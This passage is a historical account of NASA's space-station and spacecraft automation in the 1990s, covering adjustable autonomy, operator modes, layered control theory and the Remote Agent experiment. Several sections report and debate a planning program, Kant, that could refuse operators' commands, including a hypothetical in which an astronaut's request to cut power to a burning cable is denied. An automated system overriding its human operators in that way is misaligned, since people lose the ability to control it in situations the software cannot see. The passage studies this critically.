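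By mid-1990, Walls and colleagues reported that the system had run fully autonomously, making its own schedules, carrying them out and diagnosing several kinds of fault. At the time, its operators could choose only between fully automatic and fully manual control, and Marshall was working on modes in between.

### Did FRAMES act or advise?

NASA's papers differ on how much FRAMES could do on its own. In 1989, Walls and Lollar wrote that it advised the operator on corrective action and "in many cases" took the action itself. In 1990, Walls and colleagues wrote simply that FRAMES removed equipment from service if its explanation required it. *The SSM/PMAD Automated Test Bed Project*, from about 1991, describes FRAMES as advising the operator and acting by itself in cases that involved critical loads.

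These are different levels of authority. A program that removes equipment and then explains why is at about step 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, while one that recommends a correction for the operator to make is at step 3 or 4. Marshall may have narrowed the program's authority between 1990 and 1991, or the papers may describe the same program with varying care. The last version is closest to the advice of Imamura and colleagues, who wanted expert systems to diagnose faults and leave the corrections to something else.

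The switches and local processors operated without needing human permission in every version. The simplest parts of the system were therefore the most autonomous, and any dispute concerned only the most sophisticated part. An operator can easily predict that a switch will trip when the current passes a set limit, but it is much harder to predict how an expert system will explain a dozen reports that arrive together.

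### The theory of layered control

Control engineers were developing a general theory of such layers during the same years. Antsaklis, Passino and Wang (1988), in *Autonomous Control Systems*, designed a controller for future space vehicles with three levels. The top level communicates with the pilot or the ground and makes plans. The middle level breaks the plans into sequences of smaller tasks, and the bottom level runs the sensors and motors with ordinary numerical control.

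In one example, a pilot wants to repair a satellite. The top level checks that the repair is possible, chooses a robot and orders it to go to the satellite, open a hatch and carry out the repair. The middle level breaks the order to go to the satellite into moving to a certain point, manoeuvring around an obstacle, moving on and waiting. The bottom level receives instructions such as "go forward 10 metres" and "turn 15 degrees". Commands pass down through the levels, with reports on what happened passed back up.

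The rules about authority that Antsaklis and colleagues proposed fit the test bed well. Lower levels need a higher level's approval for some actions, but those that watch for failures must be able to act alone for safety. People can override everything. They also wanted autonomous activity to be highly visible to the crew and the ground, whereas Imamura and colleagues had defined automation as work done in a way that is "invisible to the human user". A crew probably wants both, to be able to ignore the power system until something fails and then to see exactly what the machine has done.

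According to the Marshall presentation, engineers arrived at the layers by listing everything the power system had to do, ranking the jobs by urgency and placing the most urgent ones nearest the loads. Anyone who starts from a list of deadlines could arrive at the same arrangement, so the likeness does not show that Marshall took its design from control theory.

Antsaklis and colleagues credited the principle behind their levels to George Saridis, a control engineer at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, who called it "increasing precision with decreasing intelligence." Precision here means fineness of detail in time and measurement, rather than correctness. A remote power controller responds to changes in current within microseconds but has no information about what the current is for. Maestro deals with experiments, crew members and priorities, and its event lists cover half an hour at a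 time.

According to *A Boltzmann machine for the organization of intelligent machines*, the principle began as an intuition in 1979, and Saridis derived it mathematically in 1988. He published the derivation as Saridis (1989), *Analytic formulation of the principle of increasing precision with decreasing intelligence*. The mathematics is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Saridis and Valavanis (1988) proposed entropy as a common measure for all three levels, so that controlling the whole machine means minimizing the total entropy.

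The top level is the most unusual part. Saridis, in *Architectures for Intelligent Machines*, treats a plan as a chain of basic actions and objects, which form the points, or nodes, of a network. For each node *i* he calculates a flow of knowledge:

Rᵢ = αᵢ + ½ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here pᵢ is the probability that node *i* is active for a given command, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between nodes *i* and *j*, and αᵢ is a constant that keeps the probabilities within bounds. The flow has a probability of e^(−Rᵢ), and the entropy of the whole network is:

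H = Σᵢ Rᵢ e^(−Rᵢ)

The machine searches for the chain with the lowest entropy. A node with a flow of 1 adds about 0.37 to the total, and one with a flow of 3 adds about 0.15, so above a flow of 1 the search favours strongly linked actions. After each job, the machine compares the result with its estimate and adjusts the probabilities and links. Without that feedback, low entropy would show only that a plan was familiar, not that it worked.

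For the middle level, Saridis divides the uncertainty in two:

H(M) = H(E) + H(T|E)

H(E) is the uncertainty in the surroundings. H(T|E) is the uncertainty that remains in turning a task into actions once the surroundings are known. Only H(T|E) can shrink as the machine learns. At the bottom level, entropy measures the complexity of the control, which rises with the precision required.

Saridis was building a robot for construction in space, and Marshall's programs worked differently. They used rules, schedules and guided searches, and could choose which load to shed without calculating entropy. The theory explains the test bed's structure much better than the programs in it. Its supporters also acknowledged gaps. Antsaklis and colleagues pointed out that engineers had well-developed methods for analysing numerical controllers, but very few for programs that reason with symbols and none for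 systems that combined the two. They therefore recommended conventional methods wherever those were adequate.

### Plans for the real station

Marshall planned to move the software to the station in stages. Control centres on the ground would use it first, diagnosing faults from data sent down from the station. Astronauts would then take a portable workstation aboard, load the programs onto it and connect it to the station's data. Later, NASA would install more capable switches and finally build the computers permanently into the station's racks. At each stage, engineers could check the programs before giving them a larger part in running the station.

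Marshall was also connecting the test bed to one at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Ohio, which was responsible for generating and storing the station's power. The two systems were to negotiate, with Marshall's scheduler sending requests for power and Lewis's replying with what was available. By about 1991, they had handled one simple fault together.

The station's own design was a larger obstacle. Marshall's engineers expected they would have to disable many of the test bed's advanced features, especially in the switches, sensors and local processors, to make it behave like the planned station. Those features acted fast enough to make the test bed safe to leave unattended. Without them, the programs could still have diagnosed faults and advised people, but they could not have restored a furnace's power in three seconds.

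Marshall timed its demonstrations to influence the final design reviews for the module's power system, which were due in early 1993. That year the US government ordered a redesign of Freedom, which led to the International Space Station.

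## How could an operator take part of the control and leave the rest automatic?

Work on the test bed continued after the redesign, and Martin Marietta's final report is dated May 1994. In *Intermediate Levels of Autonomy within the SSM/PMAD Breadboard*, Marshall engineers Dugal-Whitehead and Walls (1995) described a problem that the original plan had overlooked. The first goal had been a power system that never needed human intervention, but its users regularly wanted to change what it was doing.

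A user might want to run an experiment ten minutes longer or keep one suspicious switch open. To do either, the user had to take manual control of the whole test bed, which disabled fault detection, the running of the schedule and the procedures that specialists had written into the software. Someone who wanted to control one switch therefore became responsible for all of them. The switches could presumably still trip automatically, but no program would diagnose the cause.

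Dugal-Whitehead and Walls argued for keeping people involved because no system can determine what people want without communicating with them, whereas most such arguments rest on the machine's mistakes. Even a power system that never made a mistake would need to be told that a scientist had changed her mind about an experiment. Better fault detection would not have solved the problem, since the users were not complaining about faults.

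### From the plan to the working modes

Marshall had known about the gap for several years. A progress report for September and October 1989, printed in NASA's symposium volume on the space station's future, *Beyond the Baseline* (1990), mentions that NASA's technology office was funding "intermediate modes of autonomy". The office was reviewing its commitments at the time, and the report expresses hope that the review would not reduce the funding.

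In mid-1990, Walls and colleagues called "semi-manual" modes an important addition still to be made. These modes would let a user modify the system without taking it over completely, and they expected this to be much safer than a choice between fully automatic and fully manual control. The following year, Lollar (1991) reported "initial work" on the modes in *The Space Station Module Power Management and Distribution automation test bed*. The Marshall presentation from about the same time describes a screen that still labeled the system's mode as Ready, Created, Manual or Autonomous, with no label for a mode between Manual and Autonomous.

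Barry Ashworth, who worked on the test bed's software, wrote a 1990 conference paper called *Managing Autonomy Levels in the SSM/PMAD Testbed*. Neither that paper nor the contractor's 1994 report is easy to find today, so the best available account of the finished modes is by Dugal-Whitehead and Walls. An operator could switch modes at any time.

| Mode | What the operator works with | What the computers still do |
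|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Displays only | Everything, though they can ask for help |
| Changing the schedule | Activities, such as an experiment | Check that the activities fit together, and turn them into switch settings |
| Seizing a group of switches | Several switches, reserved together | Run all the other switches, and work out what the seizure would disrupt |
| Seizing one switch | A single switch | The same |

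### Monitoring and changing the schedule

Monitoring was the normal mode, because the test bed could find and deal with many faults by itself. One screen showed the voltages and currents on a diagram of the power system. According to *The SSM/PMAD Automated Test Bed Project*, switches appeared green when working normally, red when faulty and brown when out of service. A second screen showed the schedule as timelines, with a line marked "Now" that advanced every minute. A third showed scheduled and actual power use on the same graph, so an operator could see if a load was using 300 watts instead of the scheduled 200.

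An operator could change the schedule. It consisted of activities, each divided into smaller tasks that listed what they needed, such as two crew members, a certain tool or a piece of electrical equipment. The description of the equipment included which switch it was connected below, so the operator could add "run the furnace" to the afternoon without remembering how the furnace got its power.

A program called the Hypothetical Scheduler let the operator prepare these changes while the existing schedule kept running. The operator first chose when the new schedule would take over from the old one. That time had to be late enough for the operator to finish making and checking the changes.

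The simplest change was to swap in another complete schedule from the database. The operator could also add an activity, remove one or change its starting time, and the program would show which positions were possible and which activities would have to be moved or removed to make room. Creating a new activity took more work. The operator could even modify an activity already running, though the timing was then more awkward. The program would not produce an impossible schedule, and nothing changed until the operator accepted the result. For this one decision, the arrangement is close to step 2 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer works out the options and the person chooses.

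### Seizing switches

Dugal-Whitehead and Walls give three reasons why an operator might want to work a switch directly rather than leave it to a schedule. The operator may be looking for a fault in the switch or in the equipment it feeds. An experiment may need power only on command instead of continuously. Or the operator may want to cut off a faulty load, or a short circuit that draws too little current for the hardware or software to detect.

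In these cases the operator "seized" the switch by notifying the system that a person was taking manual control of it. The other switches stayed automatic.

The operator could also put several switches into a named group and seize them together. If one of the switches went out of service, the whole group left manual control, and the power reserved for it became available for other work. This makes sense for equipment that is useful only in combination. For example, if a heater and its cooling fan are in one group and the fan's switch fails, there is no point in reserving power for the heater, and running it might be dangerous. Once the seizure began, the operator could still turn each switch on and off separately.

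For every switch, the operator filled in six details:

- how long they needed it;
- how much power it would supply;
- its static priority;
- its relative priority;
- whether another switch could power the same load if this one tripped;
- whether the system could test the switch after a fault.

Dugal-Whitehead and Walls do not define the two kinds of priority. Static priority was probably a fixed value, and relative priority probably ranked the request against others competing for the same power.

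Apart from the priorities, this is nearly the same information that an event list contained for an ordinary load. The rest of the software could therefore treat a seizure much like another scheduled activity, which allowed the other switches to stay automatic. The computers could plan around the seized switch using only the maximum power it might draw and for how long, whatever the reason for the seizure.

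When the operator had entered the details, the screen prompted them to run a command called "Calculate". A planning program named Kant then worked out what the seizure would do to the schedule. It could produce four results:

- No effect. No activity was using the switch or would need it during that period, and there was enough power.
- An activity interrupted. Something was using the switch, or was due to use it before the seizure ended.
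- Activities displaced. The request needed more power than was available, but its priority was high enough to remove other activities from the schedule. Kant listed them.
- Permission denied. The priority of the request was too low, or the activity using the switch or the other activities in the same load centre had priorities that were too high.

The operator saw the result before it took effect. They could then abandon the seizure, or change its details, add or remove switches, and run the calculation again. If they accepted the result, they could turn the switch on and off once the chosen period began.

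### An invented example

The following example, including its priorities, is invented, but it follows the rules that Dugal-Whitehead and Walls describe. Priorities run from 1 to 10, with 10 the most important.

A load centre can supply 3,000 watts. The schedule has already given 2,600 watts to four loads:

- 1,000 watts to a ventilation unit with priority 10;
- 600 watts to a freezer with priority 8;
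- 500 watts to a set of computers with priority 7;
- 500 watts to an experiment with priority 4.

An operator wants to run a noisy pump by hand for an hour to find out what is wrong with it. The pump has its own switch, which no activity is using, but the pump needs 600 watts and only 400 are free.

| The operator's request | Kant's result | Power in use if the operator accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 600 watts at priority 6 | The experiment is displaced | 2,700 watts |
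| 600 watts at priority 3 | Permission denied | 2,600 watts, without the pump |
| 400 watts at priority 3 | No effect | 3,000 watts |
| 600 watts at priority 3, after the experiment ends | No effect | 2,700 watts |

At priority 6 the pump outranks the experiment. Removing the experiment cuts the scheduled load to 2,100 watts, and adding the pump raises it to 2,700. The operator needed only 200 more watts but has stopped a 500-watt experiment, leaving 300 watts unused. If the experiment had a slower setting that needed 300 watts, everything would fit exactly. The test bed's database could hold several settings for one piece of equipment, each with its own power and priority, but Dugal-Whitehead and Walls do not explain whether Kant searched for such compromises.

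At priority 3, the pump request ranks below the experiment, so the pump stays off. The operator might next try running the pump more slowly or waiting, as the last two rows show. They might also raise the request's priority from 3 to 6 and run the calculation again.

If the operator wanted the freezer's switch instead of the pump's, there would be no shortage of power, since the freezer's 600 watts are already in the schedule. But seizing the switch would interrupt the freezer, so Kant could deny the request at priority 6, and at priority 9 could allow it with a warning that the freezer would stop.

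### Keeping a switch and giving it back

An operator who already controlled a switch could ask to keep it longer, draw more power through it or change its priority. Kant recalculated the effects and could reject the change if it would disrupt a more important activity. In the example, an operator who had the pump until three o'clock might not be able to keep it until four if something more important was due to start.

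When a switch tripped and the system concluded that the fault was in the switch or somewhere below it, the software put the switch into manual control without an operator's request and limited it to 1 watt, too little for almost any use. Nobody could seize a switch in this condition, but an operator could update its settings and raise the limit far enough to test it with a real load. Kant handled that update like any other, so it could refuse the power a repairer needed for the test.

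An operator who finished with a switch early could release it. Maestro, the scheduling program, didn't necessarily produce a new schedule when this happened, because the old one was still valid. The released power might therefore go unused for a while, even if another experiment could have used it.

After releasing a tripped switch, the operator had to run a separate utility, "Returning Switches to Service", to put it back into use. If the settings allowed testing, the utility turned the switch on briefly to see whether it would trip again. It then reported the switch to Maestro as available, and Maestro made a new schedule. Keeping the two commands separate was sensible, because an operator might release a switch without having repaired it.

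### The operator as a peer

Dugal-Whitehead and Walls describe the operator as "a peer among several autonomous agents". The other agents were programs, including Maestro, Kant and the fault-finding system FRAMES. A few years earlier, *The SSM/PMAD Automated Test Bed Project* had called the operator the "fourth expert", after the three expert systems. "Peer" is a stronger claim about the operator's authority, because it implies roughly equal standing with the programs and not just useful knowledge.

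This is a practical way to build software because every agent must request power in the same terms, so the planner can compare a person's request with a scheduled experiment and fit both in if possible. Under the earlier arrangement, the software could not represent a person's requests at all, and could only shut down and leave the person in control.

In other respects the operator was not much like a peer. The operator chose how much control to take, and could drop a request or replace the whole schedule. The programs could not reduce how much help they took from the operator. The interface also gave the operator special support, mainly by showing the consequences of a decision in advance. Dugal-Whitehead and Walls thought people needed this support because they are slow, make mistakes and get lost in too much data, but also credited people with powers of analysis that no computer had approached.

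The operator was most like a peer when Kant denied a request. To seize a switch, an operator needed the computer's approval, an arrangement that none of the ten steps on Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes. At step 5 the computer needs the person's approval, and at step 6 the person has time to object. The Air Force's 1981 goals and the layered controller of Antsaklis and colleagues had both left the final decision to people, but Marshall's engineers let the planner refuse them.

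### Who sets the priorities?

Kant denied requests using priorities that people had set. Whoever created an activity had to give it a priority, and whoever described a piece of equipment could also give each of its settings one. In a sense, an operator whose request failed had been overruled by another person, who might have entered the number weeks earlier and now be off duty on the ground. That person also had a reason to choose a high number, since a scientist who has waited years to fly an experiment is unlikely to call it unimportant. If everyone chooses 9, the ranking is no longer useful.

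Some priorities also changed as the work went on, because LPLMS, which ranked the loads for load shedding, kept updating its list. If Kant used that list, which Dugal-Whitehead and Walls don't specify, a request that had succeeded earlier could fail later because a crystal was almost finished. This would often be the right result, but the operator would find it hard to predict, since it would depend on rules that a programmer had written with a specialist's help.

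Operators typed in the priority of their own requests, and after a refusal they could change the details and calculate again. Dugal-Whitehead and Walls mention no limit on how high the priority could go. If there was none, a refusal was in effect a strong warning, and to get past it the operator had to state that the pump mattered more than the experiment. If Marshall did limit the priorities operators could use, the software could work the same way, but a refusal was final and whoever set the limits held the real authority.

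The problem grows when the automated power system has to work with other automated subsystems. In *Integrating the Autonomous Subsystems Management Process*, Ashworth (1992) identified two difficulties: how the subsystems would jointly set an acceptable level of performance, and how their management programs would determine which subsystem was more important.

Ashworth proposed ranking the work in stages. Each subsystem would rank its own activities, possibly with the "priority tensor" method that the test bed already used. (A tensor is an array of numbers that can have more than two dimensions, so it can record how a priority depends on several things at once.) Another process would then work out each subsystem's relative importance during operation and combine the rankings into one complete list.

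A single list makes conflicts easier to settle, but it works poorly for equipment that depends on other equipment. Suppose the power system ranks a furnace highly, while the cooling system gives a low rank to the pump that keeps the furnace from overheating. If the cooling system stops the pump to save energy, the furnace has to stop too, despite its high rank. To keep the furnace running, the pump's rank has to be raised. Ashworth's process was meant to be able to make such adjustments as conditions changed, so the rankings would have depended even less on what people first entered.

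NASA had not settled who should schedule the space station's experiments either. *Space Station Freedom Automation and Robotics* (1990), a NASA study based largely on interviews with astronauts, found that ground staff and crews disagreed. Ground staff preferred to do the scheduling on the ground, while crew members wanted some flexibility in their daily schedule and not too much work packed into their days. Whichever group got its way would also have strongly influenced what Kant allowed the other to do.

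### Should the planner be able to refuse?

Some requests have to be refused, whoever makes them, because the hardware cannot meet them. If the load centre in the example tried to supply 3,200 watts, 200 more than its limit, the local processor would have to shed a load, or the main switch feeding the load centre might eventually trip and cut off everything, including the ventilation. But Kant could also deny a request that the hardware was able to meet, and those refusals need defending because they depend on a judgement about which load matters more. At priority 3, for example, the pump could have run if the experiment had stopped, but the planner kept it off.

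The best argument for letting the planner refuse a command is that an operator may not know what depends on a switch. On a diagram of more than 25 loads, a freezer containing six months of blood samples looks much like any other load. An operator who is tired or concentrating on a noisy pump could destroy the samples with one command. A refusal does much less harm, since the operator can usually wait an hour or ask for less power. The load may also belong to somebody else. Many users share a station's power, and a planner that granted every request would favour whoever was at the controls.

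This defence works less well when the operator has information that the software lacks. One use that Dugal-Whitehead and Walls suggest for a seizure is disconnecting a short circuit too small for the system to detect. Suppose an astronaut smells burning near the cable to the freezer. The sensors show nothing wrong, so Kant has no data that would justify interrupting an important load. A request at priority 6 would fail, and the cable would stay powered.

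The astronaut could presumably enter a higher priority, and in a laboratory an engineer could turn off the power supplies. Dugal-Whitehead and Walls call a seizure an "immediate response" to a hidden fault, but the procedure they describe involves choosing the switch, filling in six details, running a calculation and confirming the result. They mention no shorter procedure for emergencies.

Other NASA engineers took the opposite approach. The NASA symposium volume that reported on the test bed also describes PI-in-a-Box, an expert system for advising astronauts during experiments on the sense of balance. (PI stands for principal investigator, the scientist in charge of an experiment.) When an experiment ran late or produced surprising data, the program proposed a new order of work. Its designers assumed that the astronauts knew the most about what was happening at that moment and "should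 always be able to override any recommendations". They also planned to let the astronauts force or block particular steps, but had not finished building this feature by 1990.

The two projects disagreed partly because they had different problems. An astronaut who ignored PI-in-a-Box mostly risked the results of the experiment they were running, while an operator who overrode Kant could take power from people who were not there to object. The argument for refusing an operator's request is therefore strongest when the operator wants more of a shared resource. It is weaker when the operator wants to turn something off because it seems dangerous, since other users lose the service but nobody takes their share of the power. Kant's rules, as Dugal-Whitehead and Walls describe them, do not distinguish between these two kinds of request.

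Astronauts' opinions give little support to refusing automation. In the NASA study managed by David Weeks of Marshall, 27 current and former astronauts and payload specialists answered a questionnaire; 81 per cent considered advanced automation desirable, and none considered it undesirable. However, they were instructed to assume that the automation would be reliable and well tested, with manual backup and ways for people to intervene, so they were approving of machines that people could overrule. In the interviews, most of the astronauts also favoured automating scientific work, but they stressed that the crew should still be able to control it and get the best out of it.

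### What Marshall demonstrated

Marshall showed that the modes could work together on real switches carrying current. An operator could watch the system, change its schedule or take over one switch while the programs kept running everything else. This was a considerable improvement on a system that lost all its expertise whenever somebody wanted to change something.

It is less clear how well the modes served the people using them. Dugal-Whitehead and Walls conclude that intermediate modes are an important part of controlling a complex system, but their paper contains no trial with operators. They do not report how many people used the modes, how long a seizure took, how often Kant denied a request or whether operators agreed with its denials. Most of the loads were banks of resistors, so a wrong refusal or seizure would have wasted some of an engineer's time. The test bed therefore could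 not show how people would behave when a crew's air or years of research depended on the result.

The engineers acknowledged a weakness in the design, which was that they had added the modes one at a time instead of designing them together. Changing one task within a scheduled activity is very similar to changing a group of seized switches, since both reserve certain equipment for a certain time, yet Dugal-Whitehead and Walls described the two interfaces as "radically different". An operator who had learned one still had to learn the other, and an operator in a hurry would be tempted to use the familiar one even where it suited the job less well. The 1990 astronaut study valued a crew member's time in orbit at roughly $35,000 an hour, so ten minutes spent puzzling over an unfamiliar screen on the station would have cost nearly $6,000.

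## How did late-1990s spacecraft software change its level of autonomy while running?

By the late 1990s, NASA's engineers wanted whole spacecraft and bases on other planets to have intermediate modes like those Marshall had built for its power test bed. They called the general property adjustable autonomy. In 1998, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues defined it in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* as the ability of an autonomous system to change to any of many levels of autonomy while it operates. A user, another system or the system itself can make the change.

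Dorais and colleagues used "level of autonomy" for four different things, which they illustrated with a Mars rover:

- how complex its commands are, since finding signs of layering in a rock takes more autonomy than driving straight for 10 metres;
- how many of its subsystems run by themselves, such as its wheels, its scientific instruments or both;
- when it overrides people, for example by blocking a command that would damage it;
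- how long it runs alone, whether for a day or a year.

Like independence and authority, these can increase separately. Overriding people differs from the rest because it takes control away from the operator instead of saving the operator work.

Dorais and colleagues were considering a crew on Mars, where a radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to travel to Earth and back. One proposed timetable for a crew of eight gave each person an hour a day to monitor, calibrate and repair equipment, whereas dozens of people watched the Space Shuttle's systems around the clock. When four people lived in a sealed chamber at NASA's Johnson Space Center for about 90 days, they spent roughly an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair, even though they had constant outside help and only a small part of the equipment a Mars base would need.

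The crew therefore needed machines that could mostly run alone, but Dorais and colleagues did not want to make them completely autonomous. Much of the work on a fully autonomous rover would go into handling situations it was unlikely to meet, and it would be simpler to build one that could call on a person for help. The crew might also want to take control themselves, for example to point the camera at something interesting while the rover kept driving.

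### Acting on plans, tasks or single devices

Johnson's control software was called 3T, for its three tiers. The bottom tier consists of skills, small control loops that might adjust a flow of acid to keep a liquid at the right pH. The middle tier, the sequencer, combines skills into tasks and checks the results. If turning on a heater fails to warm a chamber, the sequencer can turn on a second one. The top tier, the planner, works out which tasks are needed to reach a goal and when to do them.

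The team used 3T in the sealed-chamber test, in the autumn of 1997. Wheat in a separate chamber turned the crew's carbon dioxide into oxygen, and an incinerator burned solid waste, which used up oxygen and made more carbon dioxide. 3T moved the gases between them. A person could take over the work of any tier:

| Tier | What the software did | What a person could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Managed the stored oxygen and scheduled the airlock for harvests and incineration | Choose the control strategy |
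| Sequencer | Directed the flow of gases and responded to warnings | Choose the control actions, such as sending oxygen by another route |
| Skills | Operated the hardware and recorded data | Operate one controller, or take a sensor out of use for repair |

An engineer could turn off automatic control of oxygen, rearrange the flow by hand and then turn automatic control back on. The engineer's commands still passed through 3T, which did not overwrite them while manual control was active. In *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*, Schreckenghost adds that the monitoring software ran separately from the control software, so it continued to give warnings when a person was in charge. On Marshall's test bed, by contrast, engineers originally lost fault detection when they took manual control.

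3T ran day and night for 73 days. In earlier tests, engineers had spent at least 16 hours a day, or 112 hours a week, at the life-support workstation. Dorais and colleagues report that moving the gases with 3T took six to eight hours a week. They list six hours for each incineration, every four days, and three for each harvest, every 16 to 20 days. Even if those hours were extra, the total was less than 20 hours a week. The comparison probably overstates the saving, since the earlier figure may cover more of the life-support equipment than the gas transfer system, but the saving was still large.

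Schreckenghost lists four kinds of situations where people had to step in: events the software could not control or new operations, missing instruments, safety, and a user's preference for different tactics. Better software and sensors might have handled many of these cases, but not the preferences. Marshall's engineers had run into the same problem when their users wanted to run an experiment for ten more minutes.

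### Handing control back

Taking control from a machine is often easier than giving it back. Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues, in *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, point out that a robot has no record of what a person did while in charge. The person may have forgotten to secure a fastener that the robot's next step depends on, or put a tool down at a slightly different angle.

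Researchers studied the problem with a robot arm that tended a mock-up of a space experiment. A person removed a protective blanket, which the arm was too clumsy to handle. The arm then undid the bolts on the cover, changed a battery and tightened some bolts inside. Finally, it held each finished "crystal" up to a camera so that a human expert could decide whether to replace it.

By default, the system asked the user before each basic action whether the robot or the person should do it. The user could also take over the whole job by remote control or let the robot do the rest of the job, and could change this setting at any time.

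In an earlier version, the cameras periodically scanned the whole work area for changes, which was slow. In the later version, the robot looked for an object only when it was about to use it, and only if its last record of the object's position was old or an action had failed. This saved time, but it could miss mistakes that didn't involve an object's position, such as a bolt someone left loose on a correctly placed cover.

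### How the Remote Agent worked

NASA's other main project was the Remote Agent, which Ames and JPL built to run a spacecraft without a crew. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how operators could give it goals instead of detailed lists of timed commands. For example, an operator might ask it to photograph certain asteroids during the next week and run the engine 90 per cent of the time.

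1. **The mission manager selects the goals.** It stores the goals for a long period, possibly the whole mission, and passes those for the next few days to the planner. It also holds back fuel and other supplies that the spacecraft will need later.
2. **The planner makes a plan.** Suppose the goal is to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's position. This requires pictures of asteroids, so the planner gets a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software and schedules the pictures. The camera has to point at each asteroid, so the planner adds a turn if the spacecraft is facing the wrong way.
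3. **The executive carries out the plan.** It breaks each task into smaller steps and finally into commands. While the camera takes pictures, the executive checks that it stays on.
4. **The diagnosis program, Livingstone, follows what happens.** It compares the commands and the sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft, works out the state of each component and reports it to the executive.
5. **If something fails, Livingstone looks for a repair.** It might suggest resetting a circuit breaker, or closing a different valve that has the same effect. If no repair will save the plan, the executive puts the spacecraft in a safe, idle state while the planner makes a new one.

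After a fault, the Remote Agent could make the spacecraft safe and wait for its own planner. A satellite at Level 3 of the 1981 Air Force scale also made itself safe, but it then waited for people on the ground.

The executive treated a goal as a state to maintain for a set period. If the goal was to keep a device on from noon until three and the device went off at one, the executive would do whatever was necessary to turn it back on. A timed command list might have turned the device on at noon and never checked it again.

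Livingstone's method also differed from that of an expert system such as Marshall's FRAMES, whose programmers wrote rules linking symptoms to causes. Livingstone had a general description of how each component behaves when working and when failed. It searched for a combination of working and failed components consistent with all the readings.

Suppose the executive sends a command to open a valve and fill a tank. A sensor on the valve shows that it is still closed, but the tank pressure is rising. If the valve had stuck closed and both sensors were working, the pressure would not rise. An open valve with a faulty position sensor fits both readings, so this becomes the diagnosis. Nobody had to write a rule for that pair of readings. However, the diagnosis depends on the model, and a leak from another pipe that the model omits could lead to the wrong diagnosis.

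Dorais and colleagues describe a simulation that shows why a spacecraft might need to do all this by itself. A probe is braking to enter orbit around Saturn when its main engine overheats. The software shuts the engine down, but without an engine the probe will fly past the planet, and controllers on Earth are too far away to help in time. The software has already prepared a backup engine, so it makes a new plan and fires the backup once the probe has cooled. Then a gyroscope fails, and the software switches to a spare it has already warmed up.

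### Four ways to command one spacecraft

Operators did not have to choose between giving the Remote Agent a few goals and running everything themselves. Dorais and colleagues list four ways to control Deep Space 1, the probe on which NASA planned to test it:

| What the ground sends | What the spacecraft does |
|---|---|
| A traditional sequence of commands | Carries it out |
| A sequence with conditions, such as "if the camera is ready, take a picture" | Follows the conditions and recovers from faults where necessary |
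| Individual commands while a plan is running | Combines them with the plan |
| Nothing during the run | Makes its own plans and carries them out |

The example in the second row is invented. Bernard and colleagues describe another possibility, in which people on the ground prepare a plan and the executive carries it out in space. People on the ground could also change the goals during a mission, for example when the schedule for NASA's radio antennas changed.

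Planning on the ground is a useful compromise because engineers can inspect a complete plan before the spacecraft carries it out, and the spacecraft can still recover from small faults. With on-board planning, engineers approve the goals and the model but may not see the plan until the spacecraft is following it. A cautious team could start with planning on the ground and move it on board later, a gradual change of the kind Pivirotto had recommended for Air Force satellites.

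Bernard and colleagues argued that the Remote Agent was not fundamentally different from the automatic fault protection already on spacecraft. Both respond to the spacecraft's current state, and engineers can predict both within limits and gain confidence in them through testing. These similarities are real, but the limits are much wider for a planner. A conventional fault response might have a few branches that engineers can test one by one, whereas a planner that combines goals, times and equipment can produce far more plans than anyone could test. Bernard and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, noting that nobody had developed a method for testing a combination of programs like the Remote Agent on a spacecraft. Creating a first version of such a method was among the aims of their experiment.

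### The Deep Space 1 experiment

Deep Space 1 was a probe built mainly to test new technology, including an ion engine, which produces a small thrust for long periods. In May 1999 the Remote Agent took control of the probe's ion engine, camera, navigation, pointing and a group of its power switches. The probe was more than 96 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio message and its reply took almost eleven minutes.

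The main goals were to run the ion engine, take the pictures that the navigation software requested, and deal with simulated faults. Some of the faults were minor enough for the Remote Agent to continue with its plan, while others required a new plan. It also had to show that it could:

- reject goals that were unachievable and had low priority;
- carry out plans made on board and plans made on the ground;
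- keep the spacecraft in the required state when something failed;
- make several plans in a row;
- accept new goals and individual commands from the ground.

The team tested the software on several test beds, some much more realistic than others. It added new features and corrections to a release only after the whole system had completed the main scenarios on every available test bed. Engineers ran separate formal tests, mostly on the simpler test beds, which were easier to book.

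The experiment began on 17 May. JPL reports that engineers simulated four faults and that the Remote Agent responded correctly to each. In one, Livingstone identified the failure as being in a sensor instead of the device it measured. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* compares this to a car's warning light, which can come on because of a fault in the engine or in the light's own sensor. In the last simulated fault, a thruster stuck in the "off" position, and the Remote Agent switched to a different set of thrusters. The plans had also included a camera that would not turn off.

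The first run stopped because of a real fault in the executive, a deadlock, in which two parts of a program wait for each other and neither can continue. Engineers on the ground diagnosed the bug, and JPL reported that their analysis showed it was safe to continue the experiment. JPL called the bug easy to correct for future use and counted the diagnosis among the benefits of trying new software on a mission meant for testing.

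The second run started at 7:15 a.m. Pacific time on Friday, 21 May, and according to NASA it met all the remaining objectives. SpaceDaily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space* reports that a missed confirmation affected the ion engine that day. The cause was still under investigation, but the objectives did not depend on Friday's thrusting because the Remote Agent had activated the engine earlier in the week.

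Bernard and colleagues concluded that the Remote Agent had met 100 per cent of its objectives "in spite of a couple of bugs". The objectives were mostly abilities that the team had to demonstrate, without measuring how often each one worked. The experiment therefore showed that the software could run a real spacecraft and recover from several kinds of fault, but not how reliable it would be over a mission of several years. The serious bug that occurred during the few days of the experiment was a reason for caution about its reliability.

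### Why people needed another way in

None of the faults described in advance was in the Remote Agent itself. Livingstone modeled hardware such as switches and thrusters, so it could diagnose a stuck thruster but not a fault in the executive, the software that acted on its diagnoses. Adding more faults of the same kind would have lengthened the simulations without preparing the software for this fault.

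The executive was also an especially bad place for a failure. According to Bernard and colleagues, it ran the plan, carried out operators' goals and commands, protected the whole spacecraft from faults, and put the spacecraft into safe mode. Even at its lowest level of autonomy, the Remote Agent used the executive to run a traditional sequence from the ground. Operators therefore could not have relied on lowering the autonomy level to deal with a malfunctioning executive.

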